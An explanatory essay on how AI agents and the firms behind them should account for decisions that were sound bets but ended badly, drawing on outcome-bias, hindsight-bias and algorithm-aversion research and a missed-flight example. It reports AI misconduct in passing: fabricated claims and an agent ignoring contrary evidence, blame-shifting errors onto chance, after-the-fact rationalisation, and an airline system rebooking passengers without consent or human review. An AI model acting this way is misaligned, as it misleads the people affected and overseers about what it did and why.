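# How AI systems should explain decisions that were reasonable bets but went wrong

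## Reasonable bets, bad outcomes and the people affected

AI systems now make choices for people, such as which flight to book, which supplier to use or which repair to try first, and nobody can know the results beforehand. Some of these choices are sound but turn out badly. The people affected will usually want to know why, and the system or the firm that runs it owes them an answer. Sometimes the true answer is that the choice was good and something unlikely happened, but that can sound evasive. Psychologists, doctors and AI researchers have each worked on parts of this problem, including whether an answer that cites probabilities earns trust or deflects blame.

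A *reasonable bet* is a choice that was sound given the information, options and stakes at the time, whatever happened next. Decision analysts, who study how to choose well under uncertainty, have long called decisions bets. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes the decision analyst Ward Edwards, who wrote that "a decision is therefore a bet" and that one should evaluate it on the stakes and the odds.

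### Decisions and their outcomes

If a good decision can end badly, a bad one can also end well, which makes four combinations. In Amstat News' *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), a column in the American Statistical Association's magazine, the statisticians Mark Otto and MinJae Lee give each combination a name:

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound decision** | deserved win | bad beat |
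| **Unsound decision** | dumb luck | just deserts |

Poker players call losing a hand they played well a "bad beat". They call the mistake of judging a decision by its outcome "resulting". The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) explains that the correct play is the one most likely to win, even if its chance is only 51%. A player who always plays correctly will therefore still lose many hands.

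Two errors of judgement make bad beats hard to recognise. *Outcome bias* is rating a decision as worse because it turned out badly, when the outcome gives no new information about the decision's quality. *Hindsight bias* is believing, after learning the outcome, that it was more predictable than it was. Otto and Lee compare hindsight bias to watching poker on television, where viewers see every player's hidden cards and feel sure they would have played the hand better. Psychologists have found both biases in experiments. AI agents have a related problem with their own records. Nakayashiki (2026) found in *Lessons from Luck* that lessons language models wrote after a chance failure could steer later runs towards a worse tool.

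An outcome is sometimes relevant, though, so the person complaining deserves some defence. Baron and Hershey distinguish what only the decider knew from what the person judging the decision also knows. The result adds nothing for someone who already knows the odds and the stakes. But for someone who knows only the result, such as a stranded traveller who never saw any odds, a bad result is a fair first reason to suspect a bad decision, especially if the decider has a motive to mislead people about what it knew. Suspicion at that stage isn't a bias, but it becomes one if it stays unchanged after a full and believable account of what the decider knew.

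### The missed connection

Suppose an AI assistant is booking a trip and must choose between an itinerary with a comfortable layover and one with a tight connection that costs $300 less. Travellers miss the tight connection 10% of the time, and a miss costs $1,500 in a new ticket, a hotel room and lost time. The assistant books the tight connection, and the traveller misses it.

OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can already make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. But CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* reports that United cited security risks and possible breaches of federal rules as reasons for its ban.

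The expected loss from a risk is its cost multiplied by its probability:

- expected loss from a miss: 10% × $1,500 = $150
- average gain from the bet: $300 − $150 = $150

So the assistant made a reasonable bet, if the 10% figure is right. Over a hundred such bookings, the cheaper fares save $30,000 and the misses cost $15,000. But no traveller experiences the average result. Nine in ten end up $300 better off, and one in ten ends up $1,200 worse off (the $1,500, less the $300 saved on the fare). Someone who takes the trip only once may not have a poker player's comfort of knowing there will be another hand.

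The bet also depends on what a miss costs. With a saving of $300 and a 10% chance of missing, it breaks even when a miss costs $3,000, because 10% of $3,000 is $300. Above that it is a bad bet. (The probability has a threshold too: at a cost of $1,500, the bet stops paying once travellers miss the connection more than 20% of the time, which is why somebody has to test the 10% figure before leaning on it.)

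Suppose instead that the traveller is flying to a funeral. The replacement ticket costs the same, but the funeral won't be repeated the next day. If missing it would be as bad for the traveller as losing $5,000, the assistant has accepted an expected loss of $500 to save $300. Putting a dollar figure on a missed funeral is crude, but the exact figure doesn't matter here, because the bet is a bad one at any figure above $3,000.

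The airline, the timetable and the odds are the same in both versions of the story. According to the National Academies guide, a good decision needs *factual competence*, meaning that it fits the facts, and *value competence*, meaning that it fits what the decision-maker, or the organisation behind the decision, cares about. An assistant that got every number right but never considered why its user was travelling would have only factual competence. If the traveller never mentioned the funeral, how much the assistant is at fault depends largely on whether it could have asked. A user can explain in a few seconds how much a late arrival would matter, so "nobody told me" is a weak defence if the assistant could easily have asked.

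Many decisions can't be reduced to such a simple calculation. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) describe a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail with a storm coming and consults an AI tool. The tool recommends the left-hand path because it is shorter, but that path has no trees to shelter under, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. Benk and Sokol want people to judge such choices by the process behind them, but they concede that calling this one a success may strike most people as absurd. Most people may be right, because the tool correctly identified the shorter path but the hiker also needed to stay safe in the storm.

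### Bets and mistakes

Much of what goes wrong with AI agents has nothing to do with luck. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) collected 170 failed runs by AI agents, on tasks ranging from retail customer service to faults in cloud computing, and marked the step in each run from which the agent never recovered. They sorted these steps into nine causes, including invalid tool calls, misread goals and invented information. None of the nine covers a sound choice that failed through bad luck. That makes sense for their purpose, since they counted any point where the agent stopped making progress towards a correct outcome as a failure. But an engineer who used the scheme to diagnose the missed connection would find no category for it or put it in the wrong one.

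Three kinds of mistake are easy to confuse with a lost bet, because each could leave the same traveller in the same airport:

- An *execution error*: the assistant settles on the comfortable layover, then sends the wrong flight number to the booking system.
- A *misread instruction*: the traveller asks to avoid tight connections on the way out, and the assistant applies the request to the journey home.
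- A *fabrication*: the assistant tells the traveller that the airline holds connecting flights for late passengers, with no source for the claim.

Fabrication differs from honest bad reasoning, and *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to ask for help, treats it separately. In one run, GPT 5.4 had a document in its context stating that a database column did not exist, but it matched the user's phrase "stable economic conditions" to that column anyway and continued.

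This difference determines what one can truthfully tell the traveller. If a wrong flight number put them on the tight connection, saying "nine in ten people make it" would be accurate but misleading, because nobody weighed that risk and chose to take it. The firm should tell the traveller about the error, admit fault and correct it. After a reasonable bet, an admission of fault would be false, and a "correction" might make the next booking worse. Describing an error in the language of odds is *blame-shifting*, which means moving responsibility to chance, to the affected person or to another party when it belongs with the decider. In the worst case, the assistant made up the 10% figure, so it had no reasonable bet to defend even if the true rate turns out to be 10%.

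### Explanation, justification, excuse and apology

Even if a check shows that the booking was a reasonable bet, one might say several different things about it, and people often confuse them.

| | What it gives | For the missed connection |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation** | what caused the result | "Your first flight landed 40 minutes late, and the layover was only 45 minutes." |
| **Justification** | why the choice was right | "The connection saved $300, and a one-in-ten risk of losing $1,500 was worth taking for that." |
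| **Excuse** | why the decider is not to blame | "That was a bad connection to book, but the airline had given me the wrong arrival time." |
| **Apology** | an acceptance of having done wrong | "I'm sorry: I should not have booked you on that connection." |

The philosopher J. L. Austin, in *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), distinguished justifications from excuses. Someone who justifies an act accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was bad. Someone who excuses it admits that it was bad but denies full responsibility, or any responsibility at all. In Austin's example, a person who has dropped a tea-tray might offer the justification that an emotional storm was about to break out, or the excuse that there was a wasp.

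An assistant can cite a probability to accept or deflect responsibility for a decision. If it says, "I took a one-in-ten risk because the saving was worth it," it accepts responsibility for the choice. If it says, "It was only a one-in-ten chance, so nobody could have seen it coming," it deflects responsibility and makes a false claim, because it had foreseen a 10% chance of the bad outcome.

A justification gives the reasons why a decision is good, but it doesn't necessarily describe how the decider reached it, as Tim Miller points out in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The assistant might have picked the tight connection because it came first in the search results and worked out the $150 afterwards. The sum would still be correct, but it wouldn't be the reason for the choice. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) warns that a decider can also deliberately offer rational-looking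 grounds for an unjustifiable decision to discourage people from contesting it.

Explaining what went wrong is not enough. A traveller who learns that the first flight was late knows why they missed the second, but not whether anyone should have booked them on that connection. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) likewise argues that, in automated credit scoring, a technical account of how a system works is no substitute for a justification of the decision. It notes that Berlin's data protection authority has begun to require such a justification.

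A full apology is the least suitable response to a sound bet that went wrong. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) sets out the philosopher Nick Smith's twelve features of a complete apology. The person apologising accepts responsibility for a wrong, no longer endorses the decision, and promises to try not to repeat it. An assistant that would rightly book the same connection tomorrow, for the same traveller with the same stakes, cannot sincerely do any of this. It can still do other things on Smith's list, such as getting the facts straight, acknowledging the harm, and addressing the person who suffered it. We therefore need to distinguish an *apology of fault*, which means saying sorry and accepting that one did wrong, from an *expression of regret*, which means saying sorry that something happened without accepting fault.

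### Who bears the result

The *affected person* is anyone who bears the bad outcome of an AI system's bet, whether or not they were using the system. The traveller in the example gave the assistant its task and would have kept the $300, but many affected people neither set the task nor stood to gain from the bet. What affected people want to know depends on how they came to be exposed to the outcome.

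A user will want to know what happened, whether the choice matched what they had asked for, and what they can still change. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), who study accountability for AI agents, add in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that the user should see the exact itinerary, final price and restrictions before the purchase. A user who accepted the one-in-ten risk in advance is in a very different position from one who first learns of it at a closed gate.

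A customer of the firm that runs the system will also want to know whether the decision took the customer's losses into account as well as the firm's. American Airlines has a system that rebooks passengers automatically, and Gatemand (2026), in *Airline's AI rebooks passengers without asking*, reports that it moves people off flights they could still make, with no human checking its work. The system has run for three years, according to Elliott (2026), in *Since when does an airline change your itinerary without asking?*, and only the well-publicised complaints are recent. Moving a passenger who looks likely to miss a connection is a bet, and it could be a good one, but a bet that is reasonable for the airline may not be reasonable for the passenger. To judge it, one would need to know what share of the moved passengers would have missed their flights and how much a needless move harms them.

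A bad outcome can also affect third parties, who never agreed to the risk and may not know that anyone took it. Shi and DiFranzo note that a booking agent may cancel another passenger's travel, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) adds people who receive an agent's emails and people whose accounts it changes. In the travel example, suppose a colleague loses $2,000 when the traveller fails to arrive. The colleague's first question may well be whether anyone counted that loss. Including it raises the cost of a miss to $3,500 and the expected loss to $350, so a bet that looked reasonable from the traveller's side becomes a bad one.

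Shi and DiFranzo suggest that a third party may need only a short account that states the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and a way to get it corrected. Even this information is hard to find. They examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents, and 30 clearly acknowledged effects on third parties. One clearly described a way for a person to challenge what a system had done, but it was about contestable AI in general, not a specific agent. Firms may have procedures that they don't publish, but a colleague who doesn't know that an AI system made the booking has no reason to look for them.

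## How knowing the outcome changes people's judgement of a decision

People affected by a decision that went wrong usually learn the result before they hear the reasons. For example, a traveller may hear why an AI assistant booked a tight connection only after missing the flight. By then, the booking seems like a worse decision than it did the day before, and missing the flight seems to have been more likely. Psychologists have measured both effects, and their experiments give some idea of the bias an explanation has to counter.

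### The same operation, with two endings

Baron and Hershey ran the classic experiments on outcome bias. In the first, 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 short medical cases. One concerned a 55-year-old man whose heart condition had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in another the man dies.

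After a reminder to judge the quality of the thinking, the students rated the physician's decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of comparisons, the failed version higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. Many said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, so the design probably understated the effect.

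Real medical decisions are rarely that simple, and a student might have suspected that there was more to know. Baron and Hershey therefore also used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man can take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. The gamble pays $240 on average, so it is at least a defensible choice. Forty students rated what he did on a scale from −30 to 30:

| His choice | What happened | Average rating |
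|---|---|---|
| The gamble | He won $300 | 7.5 |
| The gamble | He won nothing | −6.5 |
| The certain $200 | The gamble would have won | 9.3 |
| The certain $200 | The gamble would have lost | 15.1 |

Across all the gambles in the experiment, people rated the same choice about 10 points higher when it won. Ratings also shifted by about 5 points depending on what the rejected option would have paid. This second effect is a problem for the assistant because the traveller can look up the itinerary with the comfortable layover and see that it arrived on time. If the assistant had booked that one, few travellers would have checked whether they could have made the tighter connection and kept the $300.

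Baron and Hershey asked the last eight people in their first experiment whether outcomes should count when judging a decision. Seven said no and one was unsure. The seven showed the bias anyway, and so did all four who believed they had ignored the outcome. In a later experiment with 29 students, Baron and Hershey kept a rating only if the student had said that the outcome should not affect it. A good outcome still added 2.9 points on the 60-point scale, a small effect. Some students in this line of research did defend judging by results. One wrote that if the decision were wrong, the survivors "would not be satisfied by an explanation based on statistics alone".

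Twenty students is a tiny sample. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people online. Each person read only one version, as in life, where nobody sees both endings. They used the original seven-point scale:

| Who decided to operate | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Difference | Difference in 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
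| The physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 0.90 |
| The patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.25 |

These differences are 1.10 standard deviations for the physician and 0.77 for the patient, which are large effects for psychology. Every version of the experiment gave the outcome, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from praise for success and how much from blame for failure.

Participants rated the physician and the patient almost the same when the operation worked, but judged the physician more harshly than the patient when it failed. An AI assistant is in the physician's position because it risks somebody else's money and time. One medical scenario is weak evidence about software, but it suggests that deciding for another person makes a loss harder to defend.

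Unlike the Pennsylvania students, most of the online participants thought that one *should* take the outcome into account, and only 44 said that one should not. Those 44 still rated the successful operation 0.75 points higher. So a firm that tells a traveller not to judge a booking by its result may be disputing something the traveller believes, even if the firm thinks it is common sense. Expertise doesn't seem to remove the effect, since PsyPost's *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* describes the same tendency in experienced pilots.

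### When a bad result is fair evidence

Someone who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably treat a bad result as a sign that the decision may have been poor. Baron and Hershey point out that governments don't set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. They also think it can make sense to punish people more for worse damage, because investigators can seldom establish what someone knew, and the damage is a clue to how careless that person was. They claim only that outcomes still sway people who already have all the relevant information.

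To test for this bias, the researchers tried to leave the decider with no private knowledge. They gave the students the probabilities and said that the physician knew nothing more. In some cases the patient made the decision, since a patient is unlikely to have medical information that the reader lacks. The bias was 0.48 points in those cases, compared with 0.80 when the physician decided. The drop fits the idea that people penalize physicians partly out of suspicion about what the physicians knew. In the experiment with 29 students, the physician who decided never performed the operation, so a death could not be a sign that the decider had operated badly.

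In their last experiment, Baron and Hershey made the outcome a misleading sign of how good the decision was. They asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate would choose a deck of cards for both of them. Each would win $20 if the next card was red. One deck was ordinary, and the other was a "mystery deck" with an unknown share of red cards. In two of the four conditions, the classmate chose the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one.

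Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck is short of red cards, but less sense after a red one. So the classmate who lost had decided better than the classmate who won, but the students preferred the winner. After two wins, 13 of the 29 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 less willing.

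Private knowledge can't easily explain the results with roulette wheels and cards, because there was nothing else for the decider to know. The medical results are less secure because, as Baron and Hershey admit, some students may not have believed what the experimenters told them about the physician. They count such disbelief as bias too, unless the person judging has a good reason for it.

A traveller often has reason to doubt the 10% figure, because it comes from a firm that wants to avoid paying for a hotel. The experiments therefore can't show how much of a customer's anger is bias and how much is reasonable doubt. An honest and checkable account should reduce the doubt, but the ratings from people who had the full facts suggest that some of the penalty will remain.

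### Remembering the odds as worse than they were

Everyone who read the heart case saw the 8% figure, but the stranded traveller may have seen no figure and have to guess how risky the connection looked beforehand. Hindsight bias can distort that guess.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this bias in 1975 with students at two Israeli universities. They read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some students read no outcome. Others read one of the four as the true outcome, whether or not it had happened. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read an outcome rated it more probable than did students who had read none. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points, and the largest was 23.4.

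Fischhoff then asked students who knew the ending to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still put its probability 9.2 points too high. Another group who knew the ending guessed what uninformed students had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. So people who know the ending tend to think that they would have seen it coming and that others did.

Expressed as odds, learning that an outcome had happened roughly doubled how likely it seemed. The factor ranged from 1.2 to 3.5, and it tended to be larger for outcomes that had looked improbable. Suppose we apply this to the missed connection:

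- At 10%, the odds of a miss are 1 to 9, and the expected loss is $150.
- If hindsight doubles the odds, the risk seems to have been about 18%. The expected loss rises to about $273, still less than the $300 saving.
- If hindsight multiplies them by 3.5, the risk seems to have been 28%. The expected loss is now $420, and the booking looks like a bad bet.

Fischhoff's students read about wars, riots and psychiatric patients, so these figures are only an illustration. But they show how a person with no outcome bias could do the arithmetic correctly and still condemn a sound decision because they misremembered the risk.

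Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues, in *Hindsight Bias* (2025), repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference in the planned comparisons, and an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations when they pooled the data.

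Hindsight bias is probably real. Roese and Vohs's review *Hindsight Bias* (2012) counted more than 800 papers on the subject, including work on labour disputes, terrorist attacks and medical diagnoses. But the size of the bias in a new setting is hard to predict. A person who has just missed a flight, for example, is in a very different state from a student reading about a nineteenth-century war.

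### When the decider is an algorithm

People make some allowance for physicians because they are human. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) suspected in *Algorithm Aversion* that people make less allowance for machines. They compare a driver who picks a slower route with a driver whose satnav picks it. They suggest that most people would dismiss their own mistake but hesitate to use the satnav again.

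Five studies with 2,367 people in total tested the idea. In a typical study, participants and a statistical model forecast how well business students had done, using the same details from the students' applications. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results, some saw only their own forecasts, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model or a human (usually themselves) would make ten further forecasts for them, and earned $1 for each forecast that came close enough.

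The model beat the humans in every study. Yet participants who had watched it work were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. They were mistaken to leave a better forecaster for a worse one because they had seen its imperfections, though it was sensible to learn from the 15 results. Most of those imperfections presumably weren't anyone's error, since an application form can't determine how a career will go.

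Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, ran nine studies with 4,820 people and found that participants were less willing to use even the best possible algorithm when the task was less predictable. They explain this by suggesting that the same increase in error matters more to people when a forecast is close to perfect. In an example from Chicago Booth, Dietvorst's business school, the step from a perfect forecast to one that is off by two seems bigger than the step from one off by ten to one off by twelve. People therefore favour whatever gives them the best chance of a near-perfect answer, even if it does worse on average. In an uncertain task, they tend to think their own judgement offers that chance.

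This makes a reasonable bet harder to defend, because such bets arise when nobody can be sure of the result. The traveller may compare the assistant with an imagined travel agent who would have known about the delay. Telling the traveller that the assistant is right more often than a human doesn't address that comparison. In Dietvorst and Bharti's studies, the preference held even when participants recognised that the algorithm was better on average.

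These experiments used statistical forecasters, and people may treat today's AI systems differently. Dietvorst suggested that people might see a system that learns as more capable of near-perfect forecasts, which would reduce the aversion, but he had not tested this.

In experiments reported in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), people commanded a fleet in a naval game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Players changed their strategy more after a bad result than after a good one. They often blamed the wrong adviser, and the changes they made had little to do with what had gone wrong. The analysis covers only 26 people, all video game players. Still, a traveller whose trip involved several AI agents could easily blame the wrong one, because the result arrives long after the choices that led to it.

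People also lose trust in human advisers who make visible errors. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people a simulated session with a human adviser who helped them plan their courses. In some sessions the adviser overlooked an invalid course. Somebody always caught the error, and every participant ended up with a valid schedule, but trust in the adviser still fell. When an AI assistant made the correction, participants did not trust the AI more for it. Kim and colleagues did not study errors by the AI, so their result can't show whether people forgive humans more easily. It does suggest that correcting a visible error may not restore the lost trust.

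### Hindsight in language models

Firms can ask a language model to review a decision that went wrong, and sometimes the reviewer is the model that made it. Research so far gives some reason to doubt that a model will judge the odds more calmly than an angry customer would. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, reports that Matsuura and colleagues (2026) had models compare clinical timelines and found that knowing the outcome shifted the models' judgements in a way consistent with hindsight bias.

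The bias is tricky to measure in a model. If someone tells a model that a flight was missed and asks for the probability of a miss, 100% is a reasonable answer. Jhang's own experiment deals with this by asking about 90 everyday situations in four ways:

- The model predicts the outcome without knowing it.
- The model learns the outcome and then reconstructs the prediction it would have made.
- The model does the same, with an explicit instruction to set the outcome aside.
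- The model learns the outcome and answers the original question again.

Only a shift in a *reconstructed* prediction can count as hindsight bias. A rise in the last condition may only mean that the model has taken the outcome into account. Jhang also cautions that the situations come from a public dataset, so a model may have already learned the answers in training. The experiment tested recent systems, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

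If a model does inflate past risks, it could wrongly conclude that its own bet was bad. When a firm asks the assistant to review the missed connection, the model's input already includes the miss. If the model puts the earlier risk at 28%, it will conclude that it booked badly. It might then apologise for a mistake it didn't make, or stop making bookings that are good on average, much as the lessons in Nakayashiki's experiments led models to a worse tool. The traveller would probably agree with the model, and the firm might take that agreement as confirmation, but it would be weak evidence because both of them judged the booking after learning how it ended.

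### What reduces the bias

The easiest remedy is to warn people about hindsight bias, but Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, though helping people reconstruct how things looked earlier might. In his 1975 experiments, telling people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome reduced the average distortion only from 10.8 to 9.2 points, a difference that could have been due to chance.

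*Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports a more recent experiment in which people who knew the outcome initially gave it an average probability of 58.85%. When the same people were then asked to judge it as if they did not know the outcome, the average fell to 49.22%. That drop of almost 10 points was about as large as the usual hindsight bias. Perhaps people can set an outcome aside once they have had a chance to give both answers. Or they may have lowered the second number only because the new question implied that it should be different.

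Another way to reduce hindsight bias is to consider how things might have gone otherwise. In 1977 Paul Slovic and Fischhoff showed people the results of scientific experiments and asked them to explain how the opposite results could have come about. This reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, Chen and colleagues later repeated one of the 1977 experiments with 608 people and found hindsight bias of 0.40 standard deviations. For the missed connection, this approach would mean describing an ordinary day on which the first flight lands on time and the traveller makes the connection and saves $300.

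A similar approach seems to reduce outcome bias. Sezer and colleagues (2016), whose work Aiyer and colleagues discuss, did this by drawing attention to the decision-maker's intentions before people gave their ratings. An explanation that opens with what the assistant was trying to do, before mentioning the delay, might have the same effect.

Getting the judgement before the outcome exists is even better. The students in Baron and Hershey's first experiment often repeated the rating they had already given, whatever the new ending. In the heart case, their ratings after success and after failure differed by an average of 0.90 points for the physician and 0.25 for the patient. The gaps were 1.36 and 0.86 for the people in the replication who had no earlier rating to repeat. The two groups differed in other ways, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how much an earlier judgement helps.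 An assistant could show the traveller the one-in-ten risk before booking and ask whether the saving is worth it. If the traveller says yes, that answer is a record of what they thought before the missed flight could influence them.

Asking first also gives the traveller some control, which may reduce algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) finds that people are more tolerant of an imperfect algorithm when they can modify its forecasts.

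Asking a language model for more than one answer is not a dependable fix. Jhang tested a format in which a model gives five estimates and a weight for each, but the format did not consistently reduce bias. In later tests on base rates and framing, asking for the weights raised three measures of error by between 2 and 4 percentage points. A firm can instead start a fresh copy of the model, give it only the information that was available when the assistant made the booking, and ask for the odds again. Unlike a traveller who already knows that the flight was missed, the copy has no information about the outcome to ignore.

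## Working out whether the decision was reasonable

Before a firm tells a stranded traveller that the booking was a reasonable bet, someone should check that it was. The reviewer has five questions to answer, using only what was available on the day of the booking:

1. What did the assistant know?
2. What else could it cheaply have found out?
3. Which options did it have?
4. What were the odds?
5. Whose losses did it count?

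The order of the questions matters because a good answer to a later one can't make up for a bad answer to an earlier one. If the assistant ignored a strike notice, accurate odds for an ordinary day don't make its decision reasonable.

### Knowledge and options

The main evidence of what the assistant knew is the *decision record*, which is what it wrote about the options, the odds and its reasons before the outcome. The record also has to be truthful, which is a separate problem. The times in the record matter as much as its contents. If the assistant booked a flight at nine and the airline announced a crew shortage at noon, the shortage doesn't count against the booking. It may count against the assistant for not rebooking that afternoon, but that is a second decision to be judged separately.

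Ignorance is a good defence only if finding out would have cost more than the information was worth, and that value can be estimated. Suppose the assistant was 90% sure that travellers miss this connection 10% of the time, but saw a 10% chance that the true rate was 30%. At 30% the expected loss is $450, so taking the bet to save $300 costs the traveller $150 on average. Looking up the route's history would have shown the true rate, and a 10% chance of sparing the traveller that $150 made the lookup worth $15. A $40 report on the route wouldn't have been worth buying, but if the assistant could search a database for a few cents, skipping the search was a mistake even if the traveller made the flight.

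A bet can also beat the obvious alternative without being the best choice. A third itinerary might cost $80 more than the tight connection, with travellers missing the connection only 3% of the time. Compared with the comfortable layover, it would save $220 and carry an expected loss of $45, for an average gain of $175, while the tight connection gains $150. A reviewer might forgive the $25 difference, but the firm couldn't claim that the assistant had found the best option. If the assistant never looked for a third itinerary, the firm should fix that.

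Benk and Sokol call a decision a "large-world" problem when nobody can list all the options. Besides taking either path, their hiker could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back, or called someone who knew the trail. They note that Leonard Savage, a founder of the theory behind expected-loss calculations, thought it ridiculous to apply the theory to such cases. Booking a flight is much closer to a "small world", where one can list the possible outcomes and the loss from each, though the funeral shows how easily such a list can omit what matters most. A reviewer of a large-world choice can still ask whether the assistant looked for alternatives and found out what the person wanted, but should be suspicious of any exact odds in the record.

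### What one missed flight proves

A missed flight is some evidence that the estimated odds were wrong. Among 1,000 routes that look like this one, the true miss rate might be 10% on 900 and 30% on the other 100. If one traveller flew each route, the safer routes would produce 90 misses and the riskier ones 30. The riskier routes would then account for 25% of the misses (30 of 120), although they make up only 10% of the routes.

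One miss therefore raises the probability of a 30% miss rate from 10% to 25%, so the stated odds are still three times as likely to be right as wrong. The miss shouldn't change the next booking either, because averaging over the two possibilities gives a miss rate of 15% and an expected loss of $225, which is less than the $300 saving. A second miss in a row would raise the probability to 50% and the expected loss to $300, so the bet would only break even. Successful connections are evidence for the stated odds, but it takes four or five of them to cancel one miss.

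The result depends on the initial estimate. A traveller who trusts the firm less might start with a 50% chance that the true rate is 30%, and one miss would raise that to 75%. The traveller and the firm's engineer can see the same miss, reason about it correctly, and still disagree about whether the booking was sound. They probably can't resolve this by arguing further about one flight, but more data would bring their views closer together.

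### What two hundred bookings prove

Suppose the assistant makes 200 such bookings and the true miss rate is 10%. We should expect 20 misses, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 4.2, so anything from 12 to 28 misses would be unremarkable. A count of 35 is about 3.5 standard deviations above the expected 20. Chance alone would produce a count at least that high less than once in a thousand tries, so the firm should stop quoting 10%.

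But it needn't stop making the bookings. Thirty-five misses in 200 is a rate of 17.5%, which gives an expected loss of $262.50 per booking. Together the travellers saved $60,000 and lost $52,500, so they came out $7,500 ahead, far less than the $30,000 they could have expected. Two hundred bookings are too few to estimate the rate precisely, though. It could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 23%, and above 20% the travellers would lose money on average.

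These calculations also assume that the misses are independent. If one snowstorm caused 15 of the 35, the firm has seen 20 ordinary misses and one bad day, which is much weaker evidence against the 10% figure.

### Calibration and the Brier score

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an assistant is well calibrated, travellers miss about one in ten of the connections it gives a 10% risk of being missed, and about three in ten of those it gives a 30% risk.

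The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. Take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, so 0 is perfect and lower is better. Here are the scores of four assistants that each give the same risk to all ten of their bookings, when one traveller in the ten misses the connection:

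| Stated risk | Nine connections made | One missed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 × 0.00 = 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 9 × 0.09 = 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The assistant that said 10% did best across all ten bookings. On the missed flight alone, it did worse than the assistants that said 30% and 50%, so nobody should score a forecaster only on its failures. Statisticians call this kind of scoring rule *proper*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes. Ten bookings are far too few for a real test, though, because an assistant that denied any risk scored only 0.01 worse than the one that said 10%.

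Calibrated forecasts can still differ in how well they separate risky cases from safe ones, which statisticians call *resolution*. Suppose a fifth assistant can tell that two of the ten connections are risky. It gives those two a 50% risk and the others 0%, and one of the two travellers misses the flight, so the assistant scores 0.05. Both it and the assistant that said 10% are calibrated, but only the fifth could have moved the right two travellers to a longer layover.

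### How well calibrated language models are

AI systems have become very good at putting odds on public events. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, where lower is better. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. But newer contests against live opponents are also close. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten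 best bots by 0.26 points per question, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 2026 gap could easily be due to chance.

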